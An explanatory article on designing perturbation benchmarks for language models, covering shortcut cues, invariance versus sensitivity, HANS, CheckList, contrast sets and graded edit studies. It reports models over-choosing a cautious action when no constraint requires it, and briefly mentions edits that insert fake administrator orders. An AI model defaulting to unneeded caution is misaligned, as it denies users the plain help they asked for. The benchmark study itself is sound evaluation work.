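# Benchmarks for perturbation robustness and representation stability in language models, and how to keep shortcuts from passing them

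## What a perturbation benchmark tests, and what counts as a shortcut

A perturbation benchmark is meant to test whether a language model's answer depends on what makes the answer correct or on something that merely tends to accompany it, which an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show. Its designer takes questions with known answers, edits them in controlled ways, and compares the model's responses to the original and edited versions. The model's answer should change when an edit changes the correct answer and stay the same when it doesn't. Some benchmarks also compare the model's internal state across versions, meaning the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

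A short word problem might read, *Maya had 12 marbles. Yesterday she lost 5 marbles. How many marbles does she have now?* The answer is 7. It is still 7 if the problem is reworded as *Maya owned 12 marbles until yesterday, when 5 of them went missing. How many are still hers?* But changing one word in the original, "lost" to "found", makes the answer 17.

Any controlled edit of this kind is a perturbation. The rewording is a meaning-preserving edit, because the correct answer and the information needed to reach it are unchanged. The swap of "lost" for "found" is an answer-changing edit, a small edit after which a different answer is correct. Together the three versions make up an item family. Here is how three imaginary solvers would do on it:

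| Solver | Original (correct: 7) | Reworded (correct: 7) | "Lost" becomes "found" (correct: 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out what happened to the marbles | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Always subtracts the smaller number | 7 | 7 | 7, wrong |
| Subtracts if the word "lost" appears, otherwise adds | 7 | 17, wrong | 17 |

All three solvers answer the original problem correctly. Only the one that works out what happened is a causal solver, meaning that its answer depends on the features that make the answer correct. The other two are shortcut solvers. They answer from cues, which are features of an item that predict the answer but don't make it correct. A solver that had seen the marble problem before and repeated 7 from memory would also be a shortcut solver.

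Real systems have behaved much like this. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) gave neural solvers math word problems with the final question removed, leaving only the story before it. The solvers still got a large fraction of the problems right. Models that ignored word order also did surprisingly well. Today's language models are far better at arithmetic, but a test that a solver can pass without reading the question has the same defect when used on them.

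### Invariance and sensitivity

The table shows two separate requirements, invariance and sensitivity. Let f(x) be a solver's answer to item x. The solver is invariant if f(x′) = f(x) for every meaning-preserving edit x′ of x. It is sensitive if, for every answer-changing edit x″ of x, its answer f(x″) changes to the new correct answer.

A solver that answers 7 to every problem is perfectly invariant, because invariance does not require correct answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "excessive invariance" for a real form of this fault, in which some image classifiers give the same label even after nearly everything a person would use to recognise the object has changed. Sensitivity alone is not enough either, since the solver that looks for "lost" handles the one-word edit correctly but fails on the rewording. A benchmark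 therefore needs both answer-changing edits, which the solver that always subtracts would fail, and rewordings, which the solver that looks for a keyword would fail.

A one-sided test can mislead about recent models too. In February 2026 a question spread on social media: "The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" Many chat assistants recommended walking, although the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that always picks the cautious option would also answer "drive", so it would pass a test made up only of such questions. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. One version in each pair has an unstated constraint, which a minimal edit removes in the other, for instance by replacing a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. Human raters confirmed that each edit reverses the sensible choice.

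Their score is S = p(A) − p(R), where p(A) is the rate at which a model picks the cautious, constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies, and p(R) is the rate at which it picks the same action after the constraint is removed. A perfect solver scores 1, while one that always picks the cautious action scores 0, even though it is right whenever the constraint applies. Claude Opus 4.6 always picked the cautious action when the constraint applied, but it also did so in 18% of trials where the constraint had been removed, and it ranked fourth of ten models on the paired score. GPT-5.4 picked the cautious action in 31% of trials without the constraint. The figure for human raters was about 10%, which is probably too low because the same ratings were used to select the benchmark's items. All ten models did better when tested only with the constraint in place than on the paired score.

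### Why a random split hides shortcuts

The standard way to test a trained classifier is to shuffle a dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. This guards against a system that has only memorised its training examples, but not against one that relies on cues, because both parts come from the same source. If 90% of the training items containing a certain word have the answer "no", roughly 90% of the test items containing it will too, so a rule built on that word scores about the same on both. The test score shows that the system's rule carries over to more data of the same kind, but doesn't identify the rule.

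In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this dataset: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A test set chosen at random from the same data cannot show which rule the network learned. When they moved the shapes to new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

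*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes a similar case in Urdu news. Haroon trained a classifier to detect fake news on a corpus where fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.93 on a random 20% of the same corpus (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). Haroon then ran it on a second corpus, half fake and half real, in which both kinds of article average 160 to 170 words. It labelled 99.7% of them fake, which is consistent with a rule that treats long articles as fake.

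Stronger models may also rely on such rules. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits a popular English fake-news corpus in which the genuine articles all come from one newswire and the fake ones from other outlets. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label, and none of its text, scored a perfect F1 of 1.000. Verma removed that label and the other obvious giveaways, then compared a simple word-counting model with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. DistilBERT did better on the random split, but on topics absent from training it lost 12.9 points of average precision, against 5.2 for the simple model. On an independently built set of political claims, every model's ranking of true and false statements was close to chance.

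A model can exploit a cue shared by a benchmark's items without having trained on that benchmark. If every question contains a hidden constraint, for example, choosing the cautious option is always right, and a model may have learned to do that elsewhere.

### How the problem came to light

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and had them write one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone, without the captions. It was right 67.0% of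 the time, when it should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI (also called MNLI), a successor with more varied text, it was right about 53% of the time, against a baseline of 35%.

The cues came from the workers' habits. When writing a false sentence, they tended to use "nobody", "no" or "never", or to say that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Because many of the photos showed dogs, "cat" also became a sign of falsehood. When writing a merely possible sentence, they tended to add a reason or a purpose, which made it longer. Gururangan and colleagues then removed the test items that their premise-blind classifier got right and retested three leading systems on the rest. The best system's accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.5% to 72.7%.

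Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. On one dataset, their hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published system that read both sentences scored 80.6%. They also questioned what should count as cheating. A hypothesis such as "humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" is plausible on general knowledge, and a solver that uses that knowledge has understood something, even if it has not inferred anything from a premise. Whether a feature is a cue or legitimate evidence therefore depends on the ability the test is supposed to measure, and the designer has to decide that before writing any edits.

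Replacing the paid workers with a language model does not remove the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that classifiers trained only on the hypotheses from human-written SNLI did better on a version written by GPT-4 than on SNLI itself. The stronger classifier scored 88% on the GPT-4 version and 72% on SNLI. Multiple-choice benchmarks have a similar weakness, and *BenchMarker* (2026) flags items that strong language models can answer without being given the question.

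Hiding the premise shows that a dataset contains cues, but not whether a system that reads both sentences relies on them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) addressed that question with HANS, a test designed to make systems fail if they use any of three suspected shortcuts. The broadest is to assume that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the premise, so that "the doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "the doctor paid the actor". A narrower version requires the words to be consecutive, so that "the doctor near the actor danced" would imply "the actor danced". The narrowest requires them to form a complete grammatical unit, so that "if the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "the artist slept". In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported the broadest rule and 261 contradicted it, so training on MNLI encouraged systems to learn it.

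For each heuristic McCoy and colleagues generated 5,000 sentence pairs where it gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS it did as follows, where chance is 50%:

| Heuristic | BERT when the heuristic is right | BERT when the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All words appear in the premise | 95% | 16% |
| The words are consecutive | 99% | 4% |
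| The words form a grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

People recruited online were about equally accurate whether the second sentence followed (75%) or not (77%), so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain BERT's lopsided errors. Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data brought BERT to 100% in all six cells. But in another version of the experiment, the added data contained passive sentences only in pairs where the second sentence did not follow, and BERT scored 0% on passive pairs where it did. McCoy and colleagues think BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "does not follow".

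Models can score almost the same on an ordinary test set and very differently on one built to detect shortcuts. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI items stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

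These are old models, but recent studies still find the same behaviour. Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) searched for shortcuts in a BERT model trained on MNLI and again found that it relied on word overlap and negation. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that much larger models rely on how common the words in a sentence are, and that fine-tuning on inference data increases this reliance. Ravuru and Srivastava also show why a cue's presence in the data and a model's use of it need separate tests. They had a language model edit each cue out of a sentence pair while keeping the relation between the sentences, then checked whether the classifier's confidence in the label associated with that cue fell. Of ten cues in MNLI, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, a closely related model, on six.

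Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this sort of testing into a general method called CheckList, which borrows from software engineering. It has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple items aimed at one ability, such as handling negation. An invariance test applies edits that should leave the output alone, for example changing the city in an airline complaint. A directional expectation test applies edits that should push the output a known way: adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. The invariance and directional tests need no answer key, because they compare a model's outputs with each other. (Contrast sets, hand-made edits that usually change the correct answer, date from the same year.)

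Google's commercial sentiment service changed its output in 20.8% of the city-name tests. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, had nearly equal accuracy on standard sentiment data (92.7% and 94.8%), but on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

### Looking inside the model

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any solver. When a developer releases a language model's weights, experimenters can also measure what happens inside it. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. The vector for "marbles" can thus come to reflect how many there are and who has them. The vector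 of activations at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer, and experimenters can measure how far it moves when the wording changes.

Distances alone do not show what a representation contains, so researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one property from a representation. To find out whether a layer records that Maya's marbles decreased, one would collect representations for many such stories, label each "gain" or "loss", train the probe on some and test it on the others. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains the information, but the model may not use it. BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, yet the BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained scored 0% on sentences with the two swapped. They concluded that the information was most likely available and that the model had not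 learned from MNLI to apply it to inference.

A correct output does not show how the model produced it. When Li and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on the car-wash question, only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on all six phrasings. They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and tracked the model's relative preference for walking. If the need to bring the car had determined the answer, distance should have made no difference. But the preference fell with distance along the same kind of curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. This evidence comes from output probabilities, and Li and colleagues make no claims about the computation behind them.

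The 100 BERT models with matching MNLI scores also differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used syntax and another that worked more or less from an unordered bag of words. Juneja and colleagues had earlier found that the two groups lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

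Stability of internal representations, like stability of answers, should be tested with edits that change a problem's meaning as well as edits that preserve it. A model that always subtracts could have almost identical representations for "lost" and "found", and would seem stable if only stability were measured. Ideally, the representation changes very little when the marble problem is reworded but changes clearly when the marbles are found instead of lost.

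## Edits that keep the answer the same

A meaning-preserving edit can change a question's appearance a great deal. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, count most misspellings as harmless, for example: a misspelled word may reach the model as a different set of tokens, but the person asking still expects the same answer. Here are seven common types, applied to the marble problem:

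| Edit | Example | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Typing noise | Maya had 12 marbels. Yesterdya she lost 5 marbles... | The model depends on exact spelling |
| Formatting | PROBLEM: Maya had 12 marbles... ANSWER: | It depends on layout, capitals or punctuation |
| Renaming | Ingrid had 12 washers. Yesterday she lost 5 washers... | It depends on familiar names and objects |
| Rewording | Maya owned 12 marbles until yesterday, when 5 of them went missing... | It depends on keywords or remembered phrasing |
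| Reordering | Maya lost 5 marbles yesterday. Before that she had 12... | It takes the numbers in the order they appear |
| Irrelevant sentence | ...Her brother has 9 toy cars... | It uses every number it sees |
| Added length | The same facts inside a page about Maya's week | It loses facts in longer texts |

Any of these edits can change the answer by mistake. Typing noise must leave numbers and formulas alone. An added sentence can mention the brother's toy cars, but it can't have him give Maya 3 marbles, because that changes the answer. Renaming has to be consistent throughout. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) renames the variables in advanced math problems, which leaves the proof unchanged, so it treats a new error as a sign that the model lost track of what each name stood for.

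A changed answer can also have more than one cause. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two small models did worse on reworded science questions than on the originals. The models may have memorised the originals or may handle unfamiliar phrasing badly, and the drop in accuracy looks the same either way.

### Formatting

The best-known evidence on formatting comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which defines a small grammar of prompt formats. The grammar varies the separators, the spacing, the numbering of options and the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage", but not the wording. Sclar and colleagues sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification tasks and measured the spread, or accuracy under the best format minus accuracy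 under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the spread for LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 points on one task. In one example, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

Later work attributes part of this to how answers are graded. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the other options. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared that method with having a second language model judge the answers. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy across 12 prompt templates had a standard deviation of 28 points under probability scoring and about half a point under the judge. But some sensitivity remained. When people graded a sample of answers from six benchmarks, 27% of the questions had answers that were correct under some templates and wrong under others.

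An unlucky formatting choice can still lower a score sharply. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average over 30 characters was 69.3%, so most of them lowered the score far less than the question mark did.

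Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to these edits. Su and colleagues saw no improvement from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one. But in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger size, fine-tuning and solved examples in the prompt all reduce sensitivity across 50 open models. They measured changes in how parts of the prompt combine to produce the output score, so the two results are not directly comparable.

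### Producing and checking the edits

A designer who wants hundreds or thousands of valid edits needs a production process. A reasonable one has six steps:

1. Generate several candidates per item. Ordinary code can produce typos and formats, while a language model usually writes the rewordings.
2. Check that the quantities and the answer survive. A program can confirm that every number is still there. *CombEval* (2026) goes further with counting problems, accepting a rewording only if it still encodes the same formal problem.
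3. Check entailment, meaning that each text follows from the other.
4. Have people audit a sample.
5. Measure how much each edit actually changed the text.
6. Discard the failures and report how many there were.

The entailment check for rewordings has to run in both directions. Suppose a rewording says that Maya had 12 marbles, lost 5 yesterday and gave 2 away this morning. Every statement in the original follows from it, but the answer is now 5. Only the reverse check catches this, because the original doesn't imply that she gave any away. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives a simpler example, that someone who dislikes chihuahuas may still love dogs. When the edit adds irrelevant sentences, the reverse check always fails, so a person or a model has to judge whether the new material affects the answer.

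A similarity score can't replace these checks, because two sentences can score as very similar and still mean opposite things, as when one drops the word "not". Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, compared vectors computed from the original and restated sentences, and took similarities of roughly 62% to 78% as evidence that the meaning had survived.

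Audits of these edits have found very different error rates. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to judge 2,400 edits of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words, and it found only five failures. Some failures came from splitting phrases like "greater than" or deleting a word like "of" from a statement about quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. The human audit in *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) covered 50 supposedly harmless paraphrases of written explanations, and only 72% were strictly valid (86% under a more lenient standard). If a quarter of a benchmark's rewordings are faulty, a model could be right to change many of its answers.

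Even a few bad items can change a ranking when models score close together. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) reports four incorrect paraphrases among 129 groups of problems in MathCheck, a published math benchmark. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. In the paper's own dataset, 7 of 15 audited rewordings of logical connectives (such as "exactly when" for "if and only if") were wrong.

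They found these errors with little effort by flagging any rewording that most models failed after passing the original. This is a good way to decide which rewordings to read first. But it also flags valid rewordings that most models fail, and deleting those automatically would remove the kind of failure the benchmark is meant to detect.

*Say It Another Way* (2025) keeps the original sentence when no paraphrase passes its filters. An unchanged item can't reveal sensitivity to wording, so counting it as a variant makes a model look more stable than it is.

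### Golsefid's graded test

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, carried out most of this process, but without the human audit. The study started with the 100 grade-school math problems that the GSM-Symbolic benchmark turns into templates. A language model edited them in seven ways, at five levels of severity. Six types of edit keep the answer the same: rewording, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, added length, and conflicting instructions, which range from a mild suggestion to a fake order from an administrator. The seventh type makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to decline or to point out what is wrong. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed the automatic checks.

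Severity depends on what an edit did, not on what the generator was told to do. If Golsefid requested a level 3 rewording and the result changed the text by only a level 2 amount, it counts as level 2. For five of the seven types, the amount of change is

score = 1 − 2M/T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Each type has its own cut-offs, so level 3 typing noise and level 3 rewording need not be equally large. Conflicting instructions get their level from how explicit the conflict is.

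This measure is crude. Moving the question to the front of the marble problem, without changing a word, gives a score of 0.42. Changing "lost" to "found" gives 0.04, although it changes the answer.

Golsefid then weights each response by the size of the edit:

stability = Σ(correctᵢ × scoreᵢ) / Σ scoreᵢ

Here correctᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, though responses to unanswerable problems can also get partial credit. Suppose a model is given two variants, one heavily edited (with a score of 0.4) and one lightly edited (0.1). Its stability is 0.8 if it gets only the heavily edited one right and 0.2 if it gets only the lightly edited one right, though its accuracy is 50% in both cases. Despite its name, stability is a weighted accuracy, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to every version would score 0.

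The collapse point is the lowest severity level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own accuracy on the unedited problems. For o4-mini, which got 98.0% of those right, the threshold is 78.4%. For phi4-mini, which got 72.3%, it is 57.8%. The table gives stability for each type of edit, with the collapse point in brackets where there was one:

| Type of edit | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
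|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Rewording | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (level 2) |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (level 1) | 0.729 |
| Added length | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (level 3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (level 5) | 0.740 (level 5) | 0.692 (level 2) | 0.561 (level 4) |
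| Unanswerable | 0.695 (level 3) | 0.662 (level 3) | 0.709 (level 3) | 0.768 (level 5) |

The two stronger models handled rewording, noise, formatting changes and extra text at every level. Of the weaker two, gpt-4o-mini did poorly when the text got longer or included distractions, and phi4-mini did poorly with typos. The performance of all four dropped sharply under conflicting instructions.

Averaged over all seven types, accuracy drops sharply at level 5, to 65% for o4-mini and 46% for gemini-2.5-flash. Much of this drop comes from the unanswerable problems, whose levels are five different kinds of problem rather than five strengths of edit. Models do worst on the kind that happens to be numbered 5, so the drop can't be read as the effect of heavier editing.

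Here is how often the models correctly declined or flagged each kind:

| Why the problem has no answer | Correct responses, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It cites fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| The value is not yet knowable | 36–74% |
| It involves a made-up entity | 33–67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–8%, but 47% for phi4-mini |

When a problem had an impossible premise, the models usually did the arithmetic and returned a number, even though the prompt told them not to invent an answer in such cases. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score on these unanswerable problems. Because only they came with that instruction, the study can't show whether any of the four models would also have declined ordinary problems under the same prompt.

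The study also covers only 100 problems in one subject. Language models wrote the edits and did most of the checking, and gpt-4o-mini graded the responses to unanswerable problems, including its own. Golsefid recommends checking a sample against human judgments. None of the four models is among today's strongest, so the scores better illustrate what a graded test can reveal than how current systems perform.

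### Random, fixed and worst-case variants

A question has far more valid variants than anyone can test, and the way a designer picks among them changes what the score means.

One option is to draw variants at random from a defined pool, as Sclar and colleagues did with formats. The average score then estimates how the model would do with a format picked arbitrarily from that pool. More draws make the average more precise, but they also widen the spread, the gap between the best and worst scores. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. When they searched 320 formats, the median spread for LLaMA-2-70B was 17.1 points. Spreads are therefore comparable only between studies that tried similar numbers of variants.

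Another option is to give every model the same fixed list of rewordings. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, then ran 34 models on them. Scores fell, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. A fixed list makes models easy to compare, but a published one can end up in training data. The types of rewording on the list can also affect which model scores best. Thomas and Thomas tested eight types and found that no model was best on all of them. When they reversed comparisons, such as by turning √x ≥ 0 into 0 ≤ √x, Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time and GPT-4o never did. When they spelled out definitions, GPT-4o did worse than Claude.

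The third option is to search for variants that make the model fail. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had one language model rewrite a problem while another checked that the meaning was intact and the target model's answer was wrong. If either check failed, the rewriter used the feedback to try again. The target model passed only if no attempt succeeded. LLaMA-3-8B failed 64% of the grade-school problems it had originally solved with up to 15 rewrites per problem, and 88% with up to 50.

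A score like this shows whether a determined opponent with a given budget can find a failure. It is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would run into one. If a model had an independent 5% chance of getting each rewording wrong, 15 attempts would find a failure on 54% of problems and 50 attempts on 92%. Anyone reporting the score therefore has to report the budget too.

Searching also tends to turn up unusual edits. If the checker sometimes misses a change in meaning, the edits it misses are likely to make the target appear to fail, so successful attacks need a stricter audit than a random sample of edits. The edits in successful attacks may also be larger than average. According to *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), the worst paraphrase of a question tends to lie farther from the original in the model's internal representations than paraphrases typically lie from each other.

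### Paraphrases written by language models

Language models wrote the rewordings in most of these studies, which can make a test easier. Language models tend to produce more predictable text than people do. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured predictability with perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier for a language model to predict. Perplexity fell by 22.6% when GPT-5.4 rewrote personal narratives, 9.4% with Claude Sonnet and 4.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that rewritten texts also vary less in complexity than the originals.

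One of the math problems in *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) shows how a rewording can help. The original mixes "dollars" with "bucks" and packs a condition and a question into one long sentence. The rewritten version uses "dollars" throughout and splits that sentence in two, and Mistral-7B answered it correctly. The answer hasn't changed, so the edit passes every validity check, but the problem is easier to read. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o did little harm to most models and occasionally helped. They note that the models may be robust to rewording, or the paraphrases may have been easier.

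Results can also depend on which model wrote the text. Moore and Shah tested how well models translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempt compiled 37.5% of the time with the original wording, 45.3% with restatements by GPT-4o mini and 47.2% with its own. GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with either set of restatements. However, the models wrote these restatements from the formal versions of the problems, so some of the formal structure may have carried over and made them easier to translate back.

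Rewording can also make a test harder by removing phrasing that the model has memorised. If it also simplifies the language, the two effects may cancel out, and neither would show in the score. Designers can check for this by comparing the perplexity of the originals and the rewordings, and by including some rewordings written by people.

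## Edits that change the answer

A solver that answers 7 to every problem would pass a test made up only of rewordings. Language models can come close to this on familiar material, where their answers may stay stable because they barely depend on the question. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 exercises from a popular programming site and deleted more and more of each description. With 90% of the text gone, the models' programs still passed the original tests about 85% of the time. The function's name was one reason, since replacing it with a neutral word lowered the figure to 65%.

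Ismailov and Asanova also reversed tasks by swapping a single word, such as "max" for "min". Only 54% of the resulting programs behaved differently from the original solution.

### Excessive invariance

This is the excessive invariance that Geirhos and colleagues described in image classifiers. The term comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), who found that even a classifier's hidden activations can stay the same when an image's content changes.

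Training a model to ignore harmless edits can make it more likely to ignore edits that change the answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that such training usually treats every edit below a certain size as harmless, even though a small edit can change the answer. By Golsefid's measure, turning "lost" into "found" is a much smaller change than moving the marble problem's question to the front, so a model trained to ignore every edit up to the size of that move would also be trained to ignore "found". A better measure of size is hard to find, because one that always placed items with the same answer closer together than items with different answers would be enough to solve the task. Each new item could be given the answer of the nearest known item.

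Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change below a set limit could alter its answer. They edited digits by hand, within that limit, to make them look like other digits. The classifier agreed with human labellers on only 12% of the edited images.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar trade-off in language models. They trained BERT on MNLI in several ways, then searched for synonym swaps that changed its answer and for antonym swaps that failed to change it:

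| Training method | Synonym swap wrongly changes the answer | Antonym swap wrongly leaves it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| A2T (trains on synonym attacks) | 22% | 57% |
| SAFER (trains on random synonym swaps) | 11% | 63% |
| Balanced (trains on synonyms and antonyms) | 26% | 34% |

SAFER made BERT the most stable when words were replaced with synonyms, but the worst when they were replaced with antonyms. A2T reduced one failure without increasing the other, and balanced training reduced both, so this trade-off is avoidable. The antonym failure rates are somewhat too high, because an antonym doesn't always change the correct answer.

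Models much newer than BERT also show excessive invariance. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the real ones.

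About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to solve the altered version. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, which might have helped but isn't a sure remedy. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that read "permanently infertile" in a puzzle about breeding rabbits, changed it to "temporarily infertile", and solved the famous version instead.

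### Why pairs expose a cue

Suppose that in a dataset of yes/no questions, those containing the word "yesterday" usually have the answer "no". One item says that Maya lost 5 marbles yesterday and asks whether she has more than before. Changing "lost" to "found" changes the answer from "no" to "yes" but leaves "yesterday" in place. A model that relies on that word answers "no" both times and gets one of the two right.

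Across many such pairs it scores 50% per item, the same as random guessing. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, it scores 0%. A random guesser gets both right 25% of the time (½ × ½) and gets all of m yes/no items right 2⁻ᵐ of the time, which is about 3% for five items.

Most real solvers are mixtures. Let c be the share of pairs on which a solver works out the answer, and suppose it follows the cue on the rest. Then

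accuracy per item = c + (1 − c)/2

score per pair = c

| Solver | Per item | Per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the unchanged cue | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Works out 60% of pairs, follows the cue on the rest | 80% | 60% |
| Works out every answer | 100% | 100% |

This solver uses the cue on two pairs in five, even though its accuracy is 80%. CausalFlip, a benchmark of causal questions, uses this kind of pairing, and all-correct scores in general are based on the same reasoning.

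The argument works only if the edit leaves the cue unchanged. Maya's pair rules out "yesterday" as the basis for the answers, but ruling out the keyword "lost" requires a rewording.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned such edits into a general method. A contrast set is a test item plus a few slightly edited versions, most with a different correct answer. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built the dataset write the edits, because they know what it is meant to test. The writers first list the abilities that matter, then edit a sample of test items to target each one. They should otherwise keep the original wording, including any cues, and avoid making the item harder.

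The people writing the edits should also avoid checking a model's answers as they work, because if they did, their edits would drift towards that model's weaknesses. They can still try a model on a handful of early edits.

Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets. In DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, they turned "shortest" into "longest" or swapped the dates of two events. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took roughly a week or less of one person's time. These are some of the results for leading systems of the time:

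| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 (sentences about photos) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited items weren't much harder for people. On four of the datasets, researchers who hadn't written the edits scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on them than on the originals.

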